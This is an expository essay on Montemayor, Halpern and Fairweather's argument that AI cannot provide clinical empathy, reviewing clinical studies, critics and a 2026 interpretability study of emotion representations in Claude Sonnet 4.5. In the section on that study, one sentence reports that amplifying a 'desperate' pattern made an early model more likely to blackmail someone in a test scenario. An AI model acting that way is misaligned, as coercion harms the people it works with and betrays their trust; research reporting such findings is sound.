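# Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather on why AI cannot replace human empathy in healthcare

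## The paper and its account of empathy in clinical care

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that artificial intelligence could not take over the part of medical and nursing care that depends on empathy. Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather are philosophers at San Francisco State University, and Jodi Halpern is a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley. The journal *AI & Society* received their manuscript in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The paper went online on May 26, according to the Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), and into print in 2022. Its examples include robotic pets for people with dementia and imagined "caring" robots for COVID-19 patients.

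Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They claim to have found an obstacle that no improvement in design, data or computing power could remove, even in principle. Much of the literature on medical AI instead treats its shortcomings as technical problems, to be overcome with better databases and better-tuned algorithms.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather limit their claim to patient care, and within it to the outcomes that empathy improves. They grant AI "enormous potential" in diagnosis, the use of resources and data gathering. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that machines will eventually simulate emotional reasoning. They allow that machines might reproduce responses related to empathy, such as compassion and sympathy, and that these might do some good in a clinic. They expect their argument to apply to other professions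 that rely on empathy, but they do not try to show it.

Each author's earlier work shaped the paper. Halpern has written about empathy in medicine since her 2001 book *From Detached Concern to Empathy*, and the paper's description of what a good clinician does is hers. Montemayor has written on how attention relates to consciousness, and the paper accordingly treats empathy as a way of attending to someone. Fairweather works on epistemic virtue, the part of the theory of knowledge concerned with whether a person got something right through skill or luck. His background helps explain why the authors care whether a response helped a patient by accident, which may puzzle a medical reader.

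### Three components, and the comparison with psychopathy

Following the psychologist Jamil Zaki, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather divide empathy into three components. Emotional empathy is being moved by another person's emotion. Cognitive empathy is recognising and representing what the other person feels, with or without sharing it. Motivational empathy is concern for the other person that moves one to help. A nurse who notices that a patient is frightened before a scan shows cognitive empathy. If the nurse also feels some of that fear, that is emotional empathy, and if concern for the patient leads the nurse to stay a few minutes longer, that is motivational empathy. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* adds a condition to emotional empathy that matters in a hospital, which is that the person sharing the emotion must still distinguish themselves from the other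 person.

Emotional and cognitive empathy can occur separately. Emotional empathy tends to produce concern, which leads people to help. Cognitive empathy can also lead someone to offer help, but possibly for quite different reasons, some of them manipulative. Montemayor and colleagues write that psychopathic patients are very good at cognitive empathy but completely lack the remorse that goes with emotional empathy. A machine that read emotions well but could not be moved by them would have the same profile, and they ask whether its builders would be creating "psychopathic" machines.

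Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather present this as a question and a risk to examine, and the comparison supports about that much. They cite no evidence for the claim about psychopathic patients. A psychopathic person who reads fear accurately also uses that reading to get something they want. A machine that reads emotion without feeling empathy need not want anything from the patient. It would exploit people only if its design, its training or its owner's interests directed it toward an aim that conflicted with theirs. The comparison does establish that reading emotion accurately is not evidence of good will.

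### Halpern's account of clinical empathy

Clinical empathy, in Halpern's sense, is a clinician's emotion-guided imagining of what a particular moment feels like or means to a particular patient. The moment can be as short as the delivery of a cancer diagnosis or as long as a difficult recovery from surgery. General knowledge, such as that most people dread chemotherapy, may help a doctor, but empathy is about how this patient feels in this situation.

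Empathy in Halpern's sense also differs from putting oneself in the patient's place. A surgeon who imagines losing a leg learns how a surgeon would react. Halpern wants the clinician to use details of the patient's life, such as their work, marriage and fears, to imagine what losing the leg means to them.

Affective resonance guides what the clinician imagines as they follow the patient's emotional shifts. Montemayor and colleagues compare resonance to stage lighting because it sets a mood and brings up associations, which direct the clinician towards a particular picture of the patient's experience. Clinicians can't resonate at will, but they can decide to pay attention and try to imagine that experience. Resonance often follows, which improves the imagining and makes the attention easier to keep up. Over years, an intention to be receptive can become a habit.

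Halpern developed this account in opposition to an older medical ideal, "detached concern". William Osler, writing in 1906, wanted physicians to be so imperturbable that their heart rate stayed steady at terrible sights, and thought this calm would let them see into a patient's inner life. By the 1950s and 1960s detachment had become the profession's official manner. Renée Fox and Harold Lief, who observed medical students, remarked that the detachment students showed when dissecting a cadaver also seemed to let them listen to patients without becoming involved. Halpern objects that detachment deprives the doctor of information. A doctor can often tell that a patient is sad or angry, but it is harder to learn exactly what about, and patients tend to keep that from someone who seems unmoved.

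Halpern is just as critical of the opposite error, in which the clinician merges with the patient. She describes an artist in her fifties whose husband left her immediately after her second leg was amputated. The woman refused dialysis. A week earlier her doctors had noted that she could expect a reasonable quality of life, but now, within a day, they came to share her certainty that her future was hopeless. They turned up her morphine, and she died. Halpern, who was on the team, thinks the doctors caught the patient's despair and never became curious about it. The case complicates any simple contrast between feeling clinicians and unfeeling machines, because the harm came from what the doctors felt. For this reason Halpern elsewhere calls clinical empathy "engaged curiosity", in which emotional resonance helps the clinician find out more. She doesn't think every visit needs it, since someone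 with strep throat may want only a prescription.

### The three benefits and the evidence for them

Montemayor and colleagues claim that clinical empathy makes care more effective in three ways: patients tell more of their history, they follow treatment because they trust the doctor, and they cope better with bad news. They say all three depend on the patient experiencing the clinician's empathy as it occurs. This involves both what the clinician feels and what the patient perceives. Doctors can seem warmer or colder than they feel, so it matters whether a study measured the doctor's feeling or the patient's perception of it.

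The authors give the example of taking a history from a patient who reports exhaustion and depression. She may have first felt physically exhausted and then become depressed when she couldn't work, or she may have woken up exhausted because she was thinking about depressing things and then lost her motivation. The order bears on the diagnosis, and only she can supply it. The authors say that patients first drop hints, such as saying very anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and say more only if the doctor seems to register that it matters.

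The main study behind this is small. In *A model of empathic communication in the medical interview*, Suchman, Markakis and colleagues (1997) reviewed 11 transcripts and 12 videotapes of primary care visits to 21 physicians, and agreed in group discussion on where emotions had surfaced and how the physician responded. Patients seldom stated an emotion outright. They offered clues, and sometimes stated the concern directly when the physician invited them to go on. In most of the interviews, the physician passed over both clues and direct statements and returned to the symptoms. Some patients then tried again, at times repeatedly and more intensely. This fits Halpern's account of hints and withheld disclosure well. But the researchers classified what was said, and did not measure what the physicians felt or ask the patients how empathic the physicians had seemed. The skills they recommend (noticing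 a possible emotion, inviting the patient to explore it, acknowledging it) are also things a clinician can do regardless of what he or she feels at the time.

The paper claims that patients do not follow about half of medical recommendations as given, that trust in the physician is the biggest predictor of whether they do, and that a major predictor of trust is the patient's perception that the physician is genuinely worried when the patient describes something worrisome. It supports these claims partly with a meta-analysis by Roter, Hall and colleagues, *Effectiveness of Interventions to Improve Patient Compliance*, which pooled 153 studies of educational, behavioural and affective programmes. No single strategy showed a clear advantage, and programmes that combined several kinds did better than programmes with one focus. These conclusions don't mention trust or a doctor's worry. The meta-analysis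 supports including an emotional component in efforts to improve adherence, but it gives little reason to rank trust first.

The chain gets better support from Kim, Kaplowitz and Johnston (2004), who surveyed 550 outpatients at a large university hospital in Korea for *The effects of physician empathy on patient satisfaction and compliance*. They used structural equation modelling, which tests whether an assumed set of pathways fits the correlations in the data. Physician empathy as patients perceived it influenced compliance through trust between patient and physician, but also through the exchange of information, the physician's perceived expertise, and partnership. In Kim's 2000 dissertation on the same question, partnership was the strongest of these factors, which Kim suggests may reflect a wish for more equal relations in a hierarchical medical culture. A single round of questionnaires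 cannot show whether perceived empathy came before compliance, since a patient who is doing well on a treatment may come to think better of the doctor who prescribed it.

The cited evidence is weakest on giving bad news. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather state that oncology patients who sensed empathy when their diagnosis was discussed sought treatment and support groups more actively, while others had longer periods of confusion and anxiety. They cite two references for this. One is *Breaking bad news* (Girgis and Sanson-Fisher, 1995), a set of guidelines developed by consensus among an Australian panel of clinicians, clergy, cancer patients and others. Its abstract describes a "paucity of empirically founded information" about the steps for giving such news. The other is a 2012 communication guide in a journal for nurse practitioners. Guidelines like these record what experienced people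 recommend, so they are weak support for a claim about how patients fare.

A study that the paper does not cite comes closer. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020) collected ratings after 41 consultations between women with incurable breast cancer and their oncologists at two Dutch hospitals. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients rated the oncologist's empathy at 85 on average, while oncologists rated their own at 62. The two sets of ratings barely correlated (r = 0.12). Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious and distressed afterwards and more satisfied, but the oncologists' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. The sample is small, and the oncologists rated how much empathy they had *expressed*, so this study did not measure what they felt either. Still, it found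 the benefit the paper describes, and that benefit was associated with the patient's perception.

Larger and longer studies also rely on the patient's view. Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for a year. Patients scored their physician's empathy on a ten-item questionnaire, and the researchers compared those whose physician scored 30 or more out of 50 with the rest. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, treatments and other factors, mean pain was 6.3 in the high-empathy group and 6.7 in the other on a ten-point scale, and mean disability was 14.9 and 16.8 on a 24-point scale. These effects are small, though larger than those the same models gave for opioids, spinal surgery or non-drug treatments. I would not rely on that comparison, since people in worse pain are more likely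 to get opioids and surgery. The gap between the groups also did not generally widen over the year, so it remains possible that patients rated their physicians more highly because they were in less pain. Randomised trials could settle whether empathy reduces pain, but the systematic review of them that Licciardone and colleagues cite found only modest benefits, based on low-quality evidence, and no follow-up beyond three weeks.

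Patients do not seem to need to be in the same room as their doctor to perceive empathy. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients who gave their general practitioner a high empathy score had about six times the odds of feeling better able to manage their health, compared with patients who gave a low score. The odds ratio was almost the same for telephone consultations (6.4) as for face-to-face ones (6.2).

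The best test of Halpern's emphasis on resonance is a Swiss study, *Impact of physician empathy on patient outcomes*. Surchat, Carrard and colleagues compared six measures of empathy in 61 primary care physicians, each filmed with four patients. Two were questionnaires about physicians' concern for others and their habit of taking another's perspective. One tested how well they recognised emotions in photographs, and two relied on trained observers. For the sixth, software sampled the pitch of both voices every quarter of a second and calculated how closely they moved together over the visit. Only this vocal synchrony predicted all three outcomes: satisfaction, the judged quality of the consultation, and trust. The estimates are imprecise (for quality, the odds ratio was 11.7, with a confidence interval from 3 to 44), and about a sixth of the recordings yielded no synchrony score. But the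 result favours Halpern's view over the older ideal, because vocal synchrony tracks how two people adjust to each other from moment to moment. Physicians' own reports of how much they care about others predicted none of the three outcomes. Those reports describe a general disposition, however, and none of the six measures recorded what a physician felt during the visit.

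## The argument that AI cannot empathise

Montemayor and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Empathy means imagining how a particular situation feels to a particular person, and affective resonance guides that imagining.
2. People do not do this by analogy with themselves, that is, by matching another person's expression to one of their own and inferring the same feeling behind it.
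3. An AI system can attribute feelings only by inference, matching what it observes to stored cases under some rule.
4. So an AI system cannot empathise.
5. Care also requires attention that an intention to help directs towards what matters for the patient.
6. AI systems have no such intention, because they lack autonomy, agency and motivation.
7. So when an AI system's output helps a patient, it does so by accident, and the system has not cared for anyone.

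Steps 1 to 4 are about how someone comes to know what a patient feels, and steps 5 to 7 are about what makes them attend to the patient at all. The authors describe the obstacle as one of principle because even a much better AI system would still be doing the wrong kind of thing.

### How people know what others feel

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, as interpreted in a 1978 essay by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, for their claim that people don't empathise by analogy. Wittgenstein noticed that people use psychological words differently about themselves and about others. Someone who says "My head aches" expresses pain, much as a wince does, without first checking the statement against the facts. Someone who says "Jones is sad" can cite evidence, such as how Jones is behaving. But nobody works out that they are sad by noticing that their own head is hanging.

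To reason by analogy, a person would first have to observe that a certain look on their own face goes with a certain feeling. They could then attribute that feeling to anyone with the same look. If people do not monitor themselves in this way, they have nothing to reason from. Montemayor and colleagues conclude that empathy is much more automatic than an inference. Resonance moves the clinician, who has a sense of undergoing an experience, to imagine something.

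Wittgenstein's point rules out one explanation of how people understand each other, but it does not show that resonance is the right one. It also fits AI poorly. Montemayor and colleagues write that AI systems can only observe their own internal states and match them to another's expressions, but a system that has learned from recordings of anxious patients learned from other people's voices and has no expressions of its own to start from. Elsewhere they describe AI more accurately, as representing a hypothetical patient and applying that representation to data about a real one. Wittgenstein's remarks about first-person reports have no bearing on that procedure, so the case against it rests on step 1, the claim that empathy requires resonance.

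### The headache, with a doctor and with an AI

The patient who says anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back" shows how the steps would apply in a clinic. Her doctor begins to feel uneasy without first reasoning that she must be frightened because he sounds like this when he is. His unease leads him to imagine what it was like for her to wake up with the headache again after thinking it had gone. Because he wants to help her, he notices the remark among the details about dates, tablets and sleep, and asks what worried her about the headache coming back. If she answers that her brother's brain tumour began with headaches, the doctor learns a piece of family history and what any reassurance would have to address. In the authors' terms, he learned this through skill, because resonance and concern guided his attention.

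Suppose an AI system takes the patient's history instead. It registers her words and the raised pitch of her voice, and labels the remark as anxious. In its training data, patients who sounded anxious about a returning symptom often feared a serious illness, so it asks what worried her about the headache coming back. The doctor asked the same question, and the patient may well give the same answer. Montemayor and colleagues would still deny that the system empathised, because it applied a generalisation about patients to her and nothing moved it to imagine her mornings. They would also say that the question was right by accident, because the system had no wish to help her that could have made the remark stand out.

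"Accident" is an odd word for this. Montemayor and colleagues allow that the system may follow a "reliable" rule, and if it asks a good question in 95 such cases out of 100, luck does not explain its success. A smoke alarm has no intention of saving anyone, but it sounds when there is smoke because engineers built it to, not by accident. The authors probably mean the word as it is used in Fairweather's field, where a success is accidental unless it comes from the agent's own competence and aims. In that sense, the system's question could be both reliable and accidental.

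But in that sense the word cannot support their practical warning that relying on AI builds in "too much luck and risk". The risk to patients depends on how often a system fails and how badly, and a reliable system with no intentions might be safer than a well-meaning doctor at the end of a night shift. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather could answer that someone who wants to help will notice when a standard question has upset the patient and will change course, whereas a trained system may not. That is a plausible prediction about performance, but researchers can test it and designers might fix the problem, so it isn't an in-principle obstacle.

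### Empathy* and attention

Montemayor and colleagues expect the objection that none of this matters if the patient benefits. Alan Turing called demands for proof of inner experience solipsistic, since nobody can verify anyone else's. Robotic pets already seem to reduce loneliness in people with mild to moderate dementia, and a machine that seemed human might also help people feel understood. The machine might offer only empathy*, which involves no feeling, but the objector thinks that would be "empathic enough".

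Montemayor and colleagues first reply that empathy* involves no affective resonance, which the objector has already granted. They add that empathy* is not even a form of attention. Anyone who thinks empathy* is good enough must assume that software can replace a clinician's conscious attention with some other routine that gets equivalent results. For Montemayor and colleagues, attention belongs to an agent who picks out what matters for a purpose and carries it through to a conclusion. The doctor does this when he goes from the anxious remark, through his concern for the patient, to his question. The AI system produces the question, but on their view no agent has reached it as a conclusion.

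Language models have a mechanism that engineers call attention, which weights earlier parts of a text when the model calculates what comes next. It might well give extra weight to "kept coming back". But Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather use "attention" to mean something an agent does for a purpose, so the mechanism's name doesn't show whether language models can pay attention in that sense.

This reply does not address the objector's claim, which was about results rather than how they come about. If patients did equally well, the routine's failure to count as attention would not harm their health. The authors also use their own term, empathy*, in two ways. They conclude that AI "lacks empathy and empathy*", yet they raise ethical objections to AI that offers patients empathy*. These positions are consistent only if empathy* first means a working substitute for attention and later means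 a convincing show of empathy.

### Whether the empathiser must feel anything

Montemayor and colleagues deny that they rely on the old complaint that machines have no qualia, though another critic might read them that way. They agree that it would be too quick to argue that a computer cannot be in a state of empathy because there is nothing it is like to be one. They write that the person who receives empathy may need qualia in order to feel that someone is empathising with them, but that the person who gives it does not. A doctor who attends to his own sensations may even do worse, because empathy calls for second-person attention, directed at the patient. The patient responds to the doctor following her emotional shifts, which he can do without being in any special subjective state.

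Footnote 23 extends the argument to artificial consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider has pointed out that we don't know whether a complex enough system of chips could be conscious. Montemayor and colleagues say that this uncertainty does not affect their argument, because even a conscious machine would lack the motivation that comes with second-person attention, which they call "an essentially social and emotional phenomenon".

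This is hard to reconcile with what Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather say earlier. They describe empathy as something we experience, trace it to "our biological conscious and unconscious mental experiences", and object to simulated empathy because it does not come from a "biological agent". Their reply about qualia also varies in strength. At one point they say the giver needs "no qualitative states", then no *special* ones, and then that the role of specific feelings in the giver "should be an open question".

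The milder version is consistent with the rest. A doctor might feel unease, sorrow or alert interest and empathise equally well, so no particular feeling is essential. But he would still have to feel something, and the argument would then depend on consciousness after all. If the empathiser needs no experience at all, biology becomes irrelevant and the argument depends entirely on motivation. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather would then have to show that nothing non-biological could have the right kind of motivation, which they assert in the footnote without arguing for it. They also remark that AI "will have to replicate" second-person attention to be clinically effective, which sounds more like a design requirement than an argument that AI cannot meet it.

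Halpern has since returned to consciousness as the obstacle. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Depresh Mode, she said that no current AI meets the conditions for human empathy, because "you'd have to have sentience or consciousness" and be able to feel emotions yourself. She also said that she never says never about developing technology. Both remarks depart from the 2021 paper, in which consciousness was not the issue and the obstacle was permanent. An interview answer is not a considered revision, but this position is more cautious and doesn't need the footnote. It would allow that a sentient machine, if anyone ever built one, might empathise.

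*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, takes this argument further. It draws on Immanuel Kant, for whom sympathy (roughly what we now call empathy) shows us what another person's situation feels like and so what we ought to do about it. On this view, AI falls short because it has no first-person experience of human interests, so it would probably misread a patient's values and preferences even if it had a full record of them. This would affect medical decisions as well as bedside manner, since a doctor deciding which diagnosis to investigate first, or which treatment to try, has to judge how much a mistake would harm this particular patient.

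Kant also disagrees with Montemayor and colleagues about what empathy is like. He called the automatic catching of another's feelings "unfree", and recommended a deliberate effort that corrects for our bias towards people close to us. Montemayor and colleagues allow for effort too, since clinicians can choose to pay attention, but they say AI cannot have the automatic part. The Kantian argument has the advantage of making a specific prediction, that AI will misjudge what matters to patients. This also makes it easier to refute, since a system that judged patients' priorities as well as doctors do would be strong evidence against it.

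### Emotion representations in language models

Montemayor and colleagues wrote that AI could offer, at best, "emotionally unengaged care through representations and rules about cases". But a large language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and is then trained further to respond as an assistant, without anyone writing rules about cases into it. Whether it forms anything like emotional states in the process is partly an empirical question, which researchers at Anthropic have examined in one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

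Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had a language model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and averaged the activity for each emotion to find a characteristic pattern. They then checked where these patterns appeared in other text. In one test, a user says they feel great, a dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and they want more. The researchers changed only the dose, raising it from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. At the higher dose, the pattern for "terrified" was much stronger just before the model's reply, although the user sounded just as happy.

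This is evidence against the idea that AI can only match expressions to stored cases, because the expression was the same both times but the model's internal state changed with what the words meant for the user. In another prompt, a user mentions weeks of sharp chest pains but is sure they are nothing to worry about. The model instead began a reply urging proper medical attention.

The patterns also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity, its preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on a chess-style rating scale. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. In eight prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express, the "loving" pattern rose just before the model answered. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language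 model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a user who writes "Everything is just terrible right now". The "loving" pattern was active before and during the sympathetic reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate patterns for the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion in a conversation. The pattern for the other person seemed to include some information about how the speaker might react. This is the closest thing in the study to affective resonance, and the separate patterns also keep the two people's feelings distinct, as empathy requires.

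Sofroniew and colleagues' findings do not show that the model empathises, and the researchers say they do not imply any subjective experience of emotion. The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for characters in a story as for itself. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. A classifier they trained to detect it did well on test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The model may recover such a state from earlier parts of the conversation, but the "loving" pattern alone is not evidence of continuing concern for anyone. Emotion patterns also do not always push the model towards kindness. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario.

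So the study weakens step 3 of the argument and leaves the claims about resonance and motivation open. One could still call these patterns "representations", but the word no longer implies that the system works without emotional engagement, only that it may not feel anything. Montemayor and colleagues say that the giver of empathy needs no qualia. If so, the absence of feeling should not matter, and they would have to explain why states that shape a model's preferences and replies could never amount to a helping intention. If Halpern's 2024 remark is right, feeling matters a great deal, and the study doesn't address it.

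### Which standard of empathy to apply

Some critics think the question of whether AI can "really" empathise is badly posed. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, list 17 ways definitions of empathy differ, such as whether the empathiser must be accurate, be conscious, or communicate what they have understood. They ask which of these matter for three medical uses. One, a system that answers patients' questions online, may only need to know roughly whether someone feels good or bad about their situation. Another, an assistant for a person with dementia, needs more detail, perhaps including what the person can see and hear on a walk home. Neither needs consciousness or feelings, though both might do better by imitating them.

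The remaining use is a "care provider", such as a therapist, whose patients must feel truly cared for. Schaich Borg and Read largely agree with Montemayor and colleagues that such a system would need real feelings, directed at the patient's welfare and connected to what it does, and that nobody knows how to build one. Their agreement is not independent support, because Schaich Borg and Read take the requirements partly from the 2021 paper and set aside whether patients need all this. But their approach usefully narrows the impossibility claim, because the headache patient could be dealing with any of the three systems, and only a care provider would need to feel something for her. Montemayor and colleagues would have to show that taking a history properly requires a care provider, and not just a system that detects the hint and asks about it.

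Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the protocol for a planned research review, object that denying AI can be empathic because it cannot feel sets a stricter standard than healthcare uses for its own professionals. In healthcare, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings, without sharing them, and communicating that understanding. AI could plausibly meet that definition. Howcroft and colleagues are responding to an article by Catrin Misselhorn and do not discuss Montemayor and colleagues, but their objection also applies to Halpern's account.

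Halpern, who criticises medical detachment, could answer that medicine's use of a cognitive definition does not show that it should use one. The usual definition is also less purely cognitive than Howcroft and colleagues suggest. They cite an analysis of existing definitions that includes caring behaviour and some emotional response, such as concern, among the components of empathy. Still, their objection has some force. If hospitals accept clinicians who understand patients and express that understanding without being moved, they need a further reason to reject a machine because it is not moved.

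One possible reason AI cannot empathise is that it doesn't share the vulnerability that carer and patient have in common. Montemayor and colleagues require the doctor to attend to the patient and want to help her, but their argument doesn't depend on his being able to fall ill himself. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, does make the connection, describing care as "grounded in mutual vulnerability". He cites the 2021 paper with approval, but he also draws on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who holds that empathy arises when people are bodily present to each other and share the condition of being vulnerable. A doctor who hears that the patient's headache kept coming back could have a brain tumour himself one day, whereas an AI system could not, however well it followed her fear.

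The reply about qualia would not defeat this argument, because being mortal does not depend on having a particular feeling. But it is unclear why the doctor's vulnerability should improve the patient's care. Wagner relies more on a related point about responsibility. If the doctor dismisses the remark and the patient turns out to have a tumour, she can demand an explanation from him, and he can admit the mistake and try to repair the relationship. An AI system cannot answer for itself in this way, but a clinician who supervises it can, and Wagner accepts AI that assists clinicians as long as the clinicians remain answerable to the patient.

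## The argument that simulated empathy is unethical, and its use in practice

Montemayor and colleagues make a separate argument against the view that something close to empathy is good enough. A defender of this view might say that doctors often fail to empathise too, so a machine that makes a decent attempt (empathy*, in the authors' term) seems worth having. In reply, the authors consider a patient who believes the machine's empathy is real and a patient who knows it is not.

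### A person with dementia

A person with mild to moderate dementia might mistake empathy* for real empathy and feel better as a result. Montemayor and colleagues accept that this benefit could be real. They see a classic conflict between beneficence, a carer's duty to do the person good, and respect for persons, which counts against doing so through a false belief.

Halpern had already met this conflict in work on artificial companions. In *Introducing Artificial Companions to Users With Dementia in Unregulated Markets*, Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues (2019) warned that these products can make users feel they are in a relationship when they may be unable to understand what using the products involves. They also raised concerns about surveillance, consent and social isolation, and noted that companies were selling the products faster than regulators could respond. Montemayor and colleagues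 summarise the group's fuller 2020 paper as arguing that deceiving someone to relieve their loneliness is serious enough that carers should turn to other means, such as supervised visits with real pets or AI that helps people connect with each other.

By this argument, a care home should prefer a visiting dog to a robotic one. The argument is less useful when nobody will bring a resident a dog, as was often the case during the pandemic. Ageing departments in 21 American states gave out more than 20,000 furry robot pets, according to a *New Yorker* report cited in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*. Withholding the robot from someone with no other company would spare them a false belief but leave them lonely.

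The amount of deception also depends on the product. Most of the research concerns pet-like robots that cannot converse. The objection applies with much more force to a talking companion that tells a woman it has been worrying about her, because those words, unlike a toy cat's purr, imply that it understands her.

### A patient who knows it is an AI

Montemayor and colleagues are more permissive when patients are competent and know they are talking to an AI. They accept an AI responder "akin to a smart journal", which gives people feedback on their feelings, much as biofeedback does for the body, and lets them reflect on it. It might make them more self-aware or guide them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Montemayor and colleagues object to calling this empathy, or even empathy*, and suggest "AI feedback on emotions" instead.

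Halpern made the same proposal on Depresh Mode in 2024. She said that when she trained as a psychiatrist, patients in cognitive behavioural therapy did much of the work at home with pen and paper, which software could replace. When asked, she agreed "100%" that companies have an ethical duty to present their products as journals and not as robot therapists.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather say that empathy helps sick and frightened people because they feel that someone else is paying attention to them, is curious about them and is worried about them. AI cannot honestly provide this benefit, because a patient who believes a machine has these attitudes has been deceived, and one who knows it doesn't will get only the kind of benefit that comes from keeping a journal.

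The claim about the informed patient is an empirical prediction. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather "would not anticipate the same clinical benefits", but they add that research is needed to test this. The prediction could be false. People cry over film characters they know do not exist, and a patient might likewise know that the machine does not worry about her and still feel accompanied. If she also disclosed more and coped better, the machine would have helped her without deceiving her, and the dilemma would fail.

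Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather also call simulated empathy manipulative because it triggers responses in the recipient's "social brain" when there is nobody at the other end. This does not close the gap, because novels do the same, and so would a smart journal that used kind phrases. Since they accept the journal, they can hardly think that triggering such a response is wrong in itself. It must be wrong because of the false belief or some further harm.

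### Lower expectations of human carers

Health systems are under financial pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care. A hospital that buys a system labelled "empathic" can say that it still provides empathy while it employs fewer nurses. Montemayor and colleagues also fear that patients would come to accept this, and that medicine would lose the expectation that a suffering person "ought to elicit real human empathy". Telling patients that they are talking to an AI would not prevent this, so Montemayor and colleagues object to the label even when nobody is deceived about the machine.

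They cite no evidence that this has happened. Wagner makes a similar prediction in more detail. He imagines a patient discharged from hospital who receives automated messages asking about pain, fever and medication. The system may catch warning signs, but no clinician is there to notice what the patient leaves out. Wagner expects that as such systems spread, institutions will judge care more by whether staff and software followed the procedure and less by whether anyone responded to the patient.

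Technology has changed medical morality before. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, mention mechanical ventilation and organ transplantation, which changed how people understand death and what doctors are responsible for. These precedents make a change in expectations plausible but don't establish its direction. Expectations in medicine can also rise, as they did in the later twentieth century, when respect for patients' autonomy replaced much of the older paternalism.

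The label also seems to contribute little. A hospital could replace nurses just as easily with a product called "AI feedback on emotions", because the savings come from cutting staff. An honest name would make it easier for patients to notice the loss and complain about it, but regulating staffing directly would better protect human contact.

### The 2024 letter and Halpern's proposals

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather returned to the subject in May 2024 in a ten-author letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). The letter opens with the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine would give its users any experience they wanted, and once inside they would not know that it wasn't real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for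 life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Applied to empathy, the thought experiment suggests that a person who only feels cared for is missing something, even if the feeling is perfect. No clinical trial could refute this, since the claim is about what is worth having, not what improves health. However, the comparison fits the person with dementia far better than the informed patient, because Nozick's user no longer knows what is real. Someone who knowingly opens a chatbot after a bad diagnosis still does, and she wants an hour's comfort, not a replacement for her whole life. Montemayor has since published a chapter, "Contemporary AI and the value of empathy" (2026).

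In a 2024 interview on Depresh Mode, Halpern said she wanted regulation of three things, beginning with advertising. One mental health company had described its tool as "powered by empathy", and took the phrase down after she criticised it in the *Washington Post*. Companion apps go further and tell users that the bot loves them, which she considers false advertising. She said some of these companies aim advertisements at people with serious depression while avoiding the rules for mental health products.

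Halpern called a ban on irregular rewards in mental health and relationship bots her most important proposal. Slot machines pay out unpredictably, which keeps people playing, and she said that social media companies use the same method. She thought validation was already somewhat addictive, so adding unpredictable rewards would draw people further away from family and friends. She was also concerned that companies were giving bots to schools for free. She feared that socially anxious children would get used to talking to software and become "customers for life". She wanted schools to pay for human therapists and to use bots, if at all, as journals between sessions.

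Only the proposal on advertising follows from the 2021 argument, since a bot that never mentioned empathy could still use irregular rewards, and a child could still rely too heavily on an honestly labelled journal. Halpern also conceded in the interview that artificial empathy will make some people feel better and already does. This is compatible with the 2021 prediction, which was only that the benefits would not be the same. But her main worry had become that people who confide in bots will not learn to be curious about each other.

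### The case for AI empathy

Three months before the letter, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues published *In praise of empathic AI*. They cite the 2021 paper as an example of the view that AI can never empathise, but they set that question aside and ask whether AI's expressions of empathy leave people feeling understood and cared for.

Inzlicht and colleagues begin their case with the defects of human empathy. People find empathy tiring and avoid it, particularly with strangers. They empathise more with members of their own ethnic or religious group, and they bend rules of fairness for those they feel for. When Inzlicht and colleagues tried prompts based on classic psychology experiments, ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies. Its responses stayed empathetic over time, did not favour one group over another, and cited fairness when it was asked to put someone ahead of others. People may also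 tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person.

So for a patient seen at the end of a night shift, the alternative to a machine may be an exhausted doctor who finds her hard to like, rather than the attentive clinician whom Halpern describes. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather compare AI with empathy at its best, but to answer this objection they would have to compare it with the care that patients actually get. The evidence that AI is impartial is thin, though, since it consists of Inzlicht and colleagues' own conversations with a chatbot. It is also not obvious that patients want impartiality. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them in particular, an idea they take from the psychologist Anat Perry, who later co-signed the *Nature Machine Intelligence* letter.

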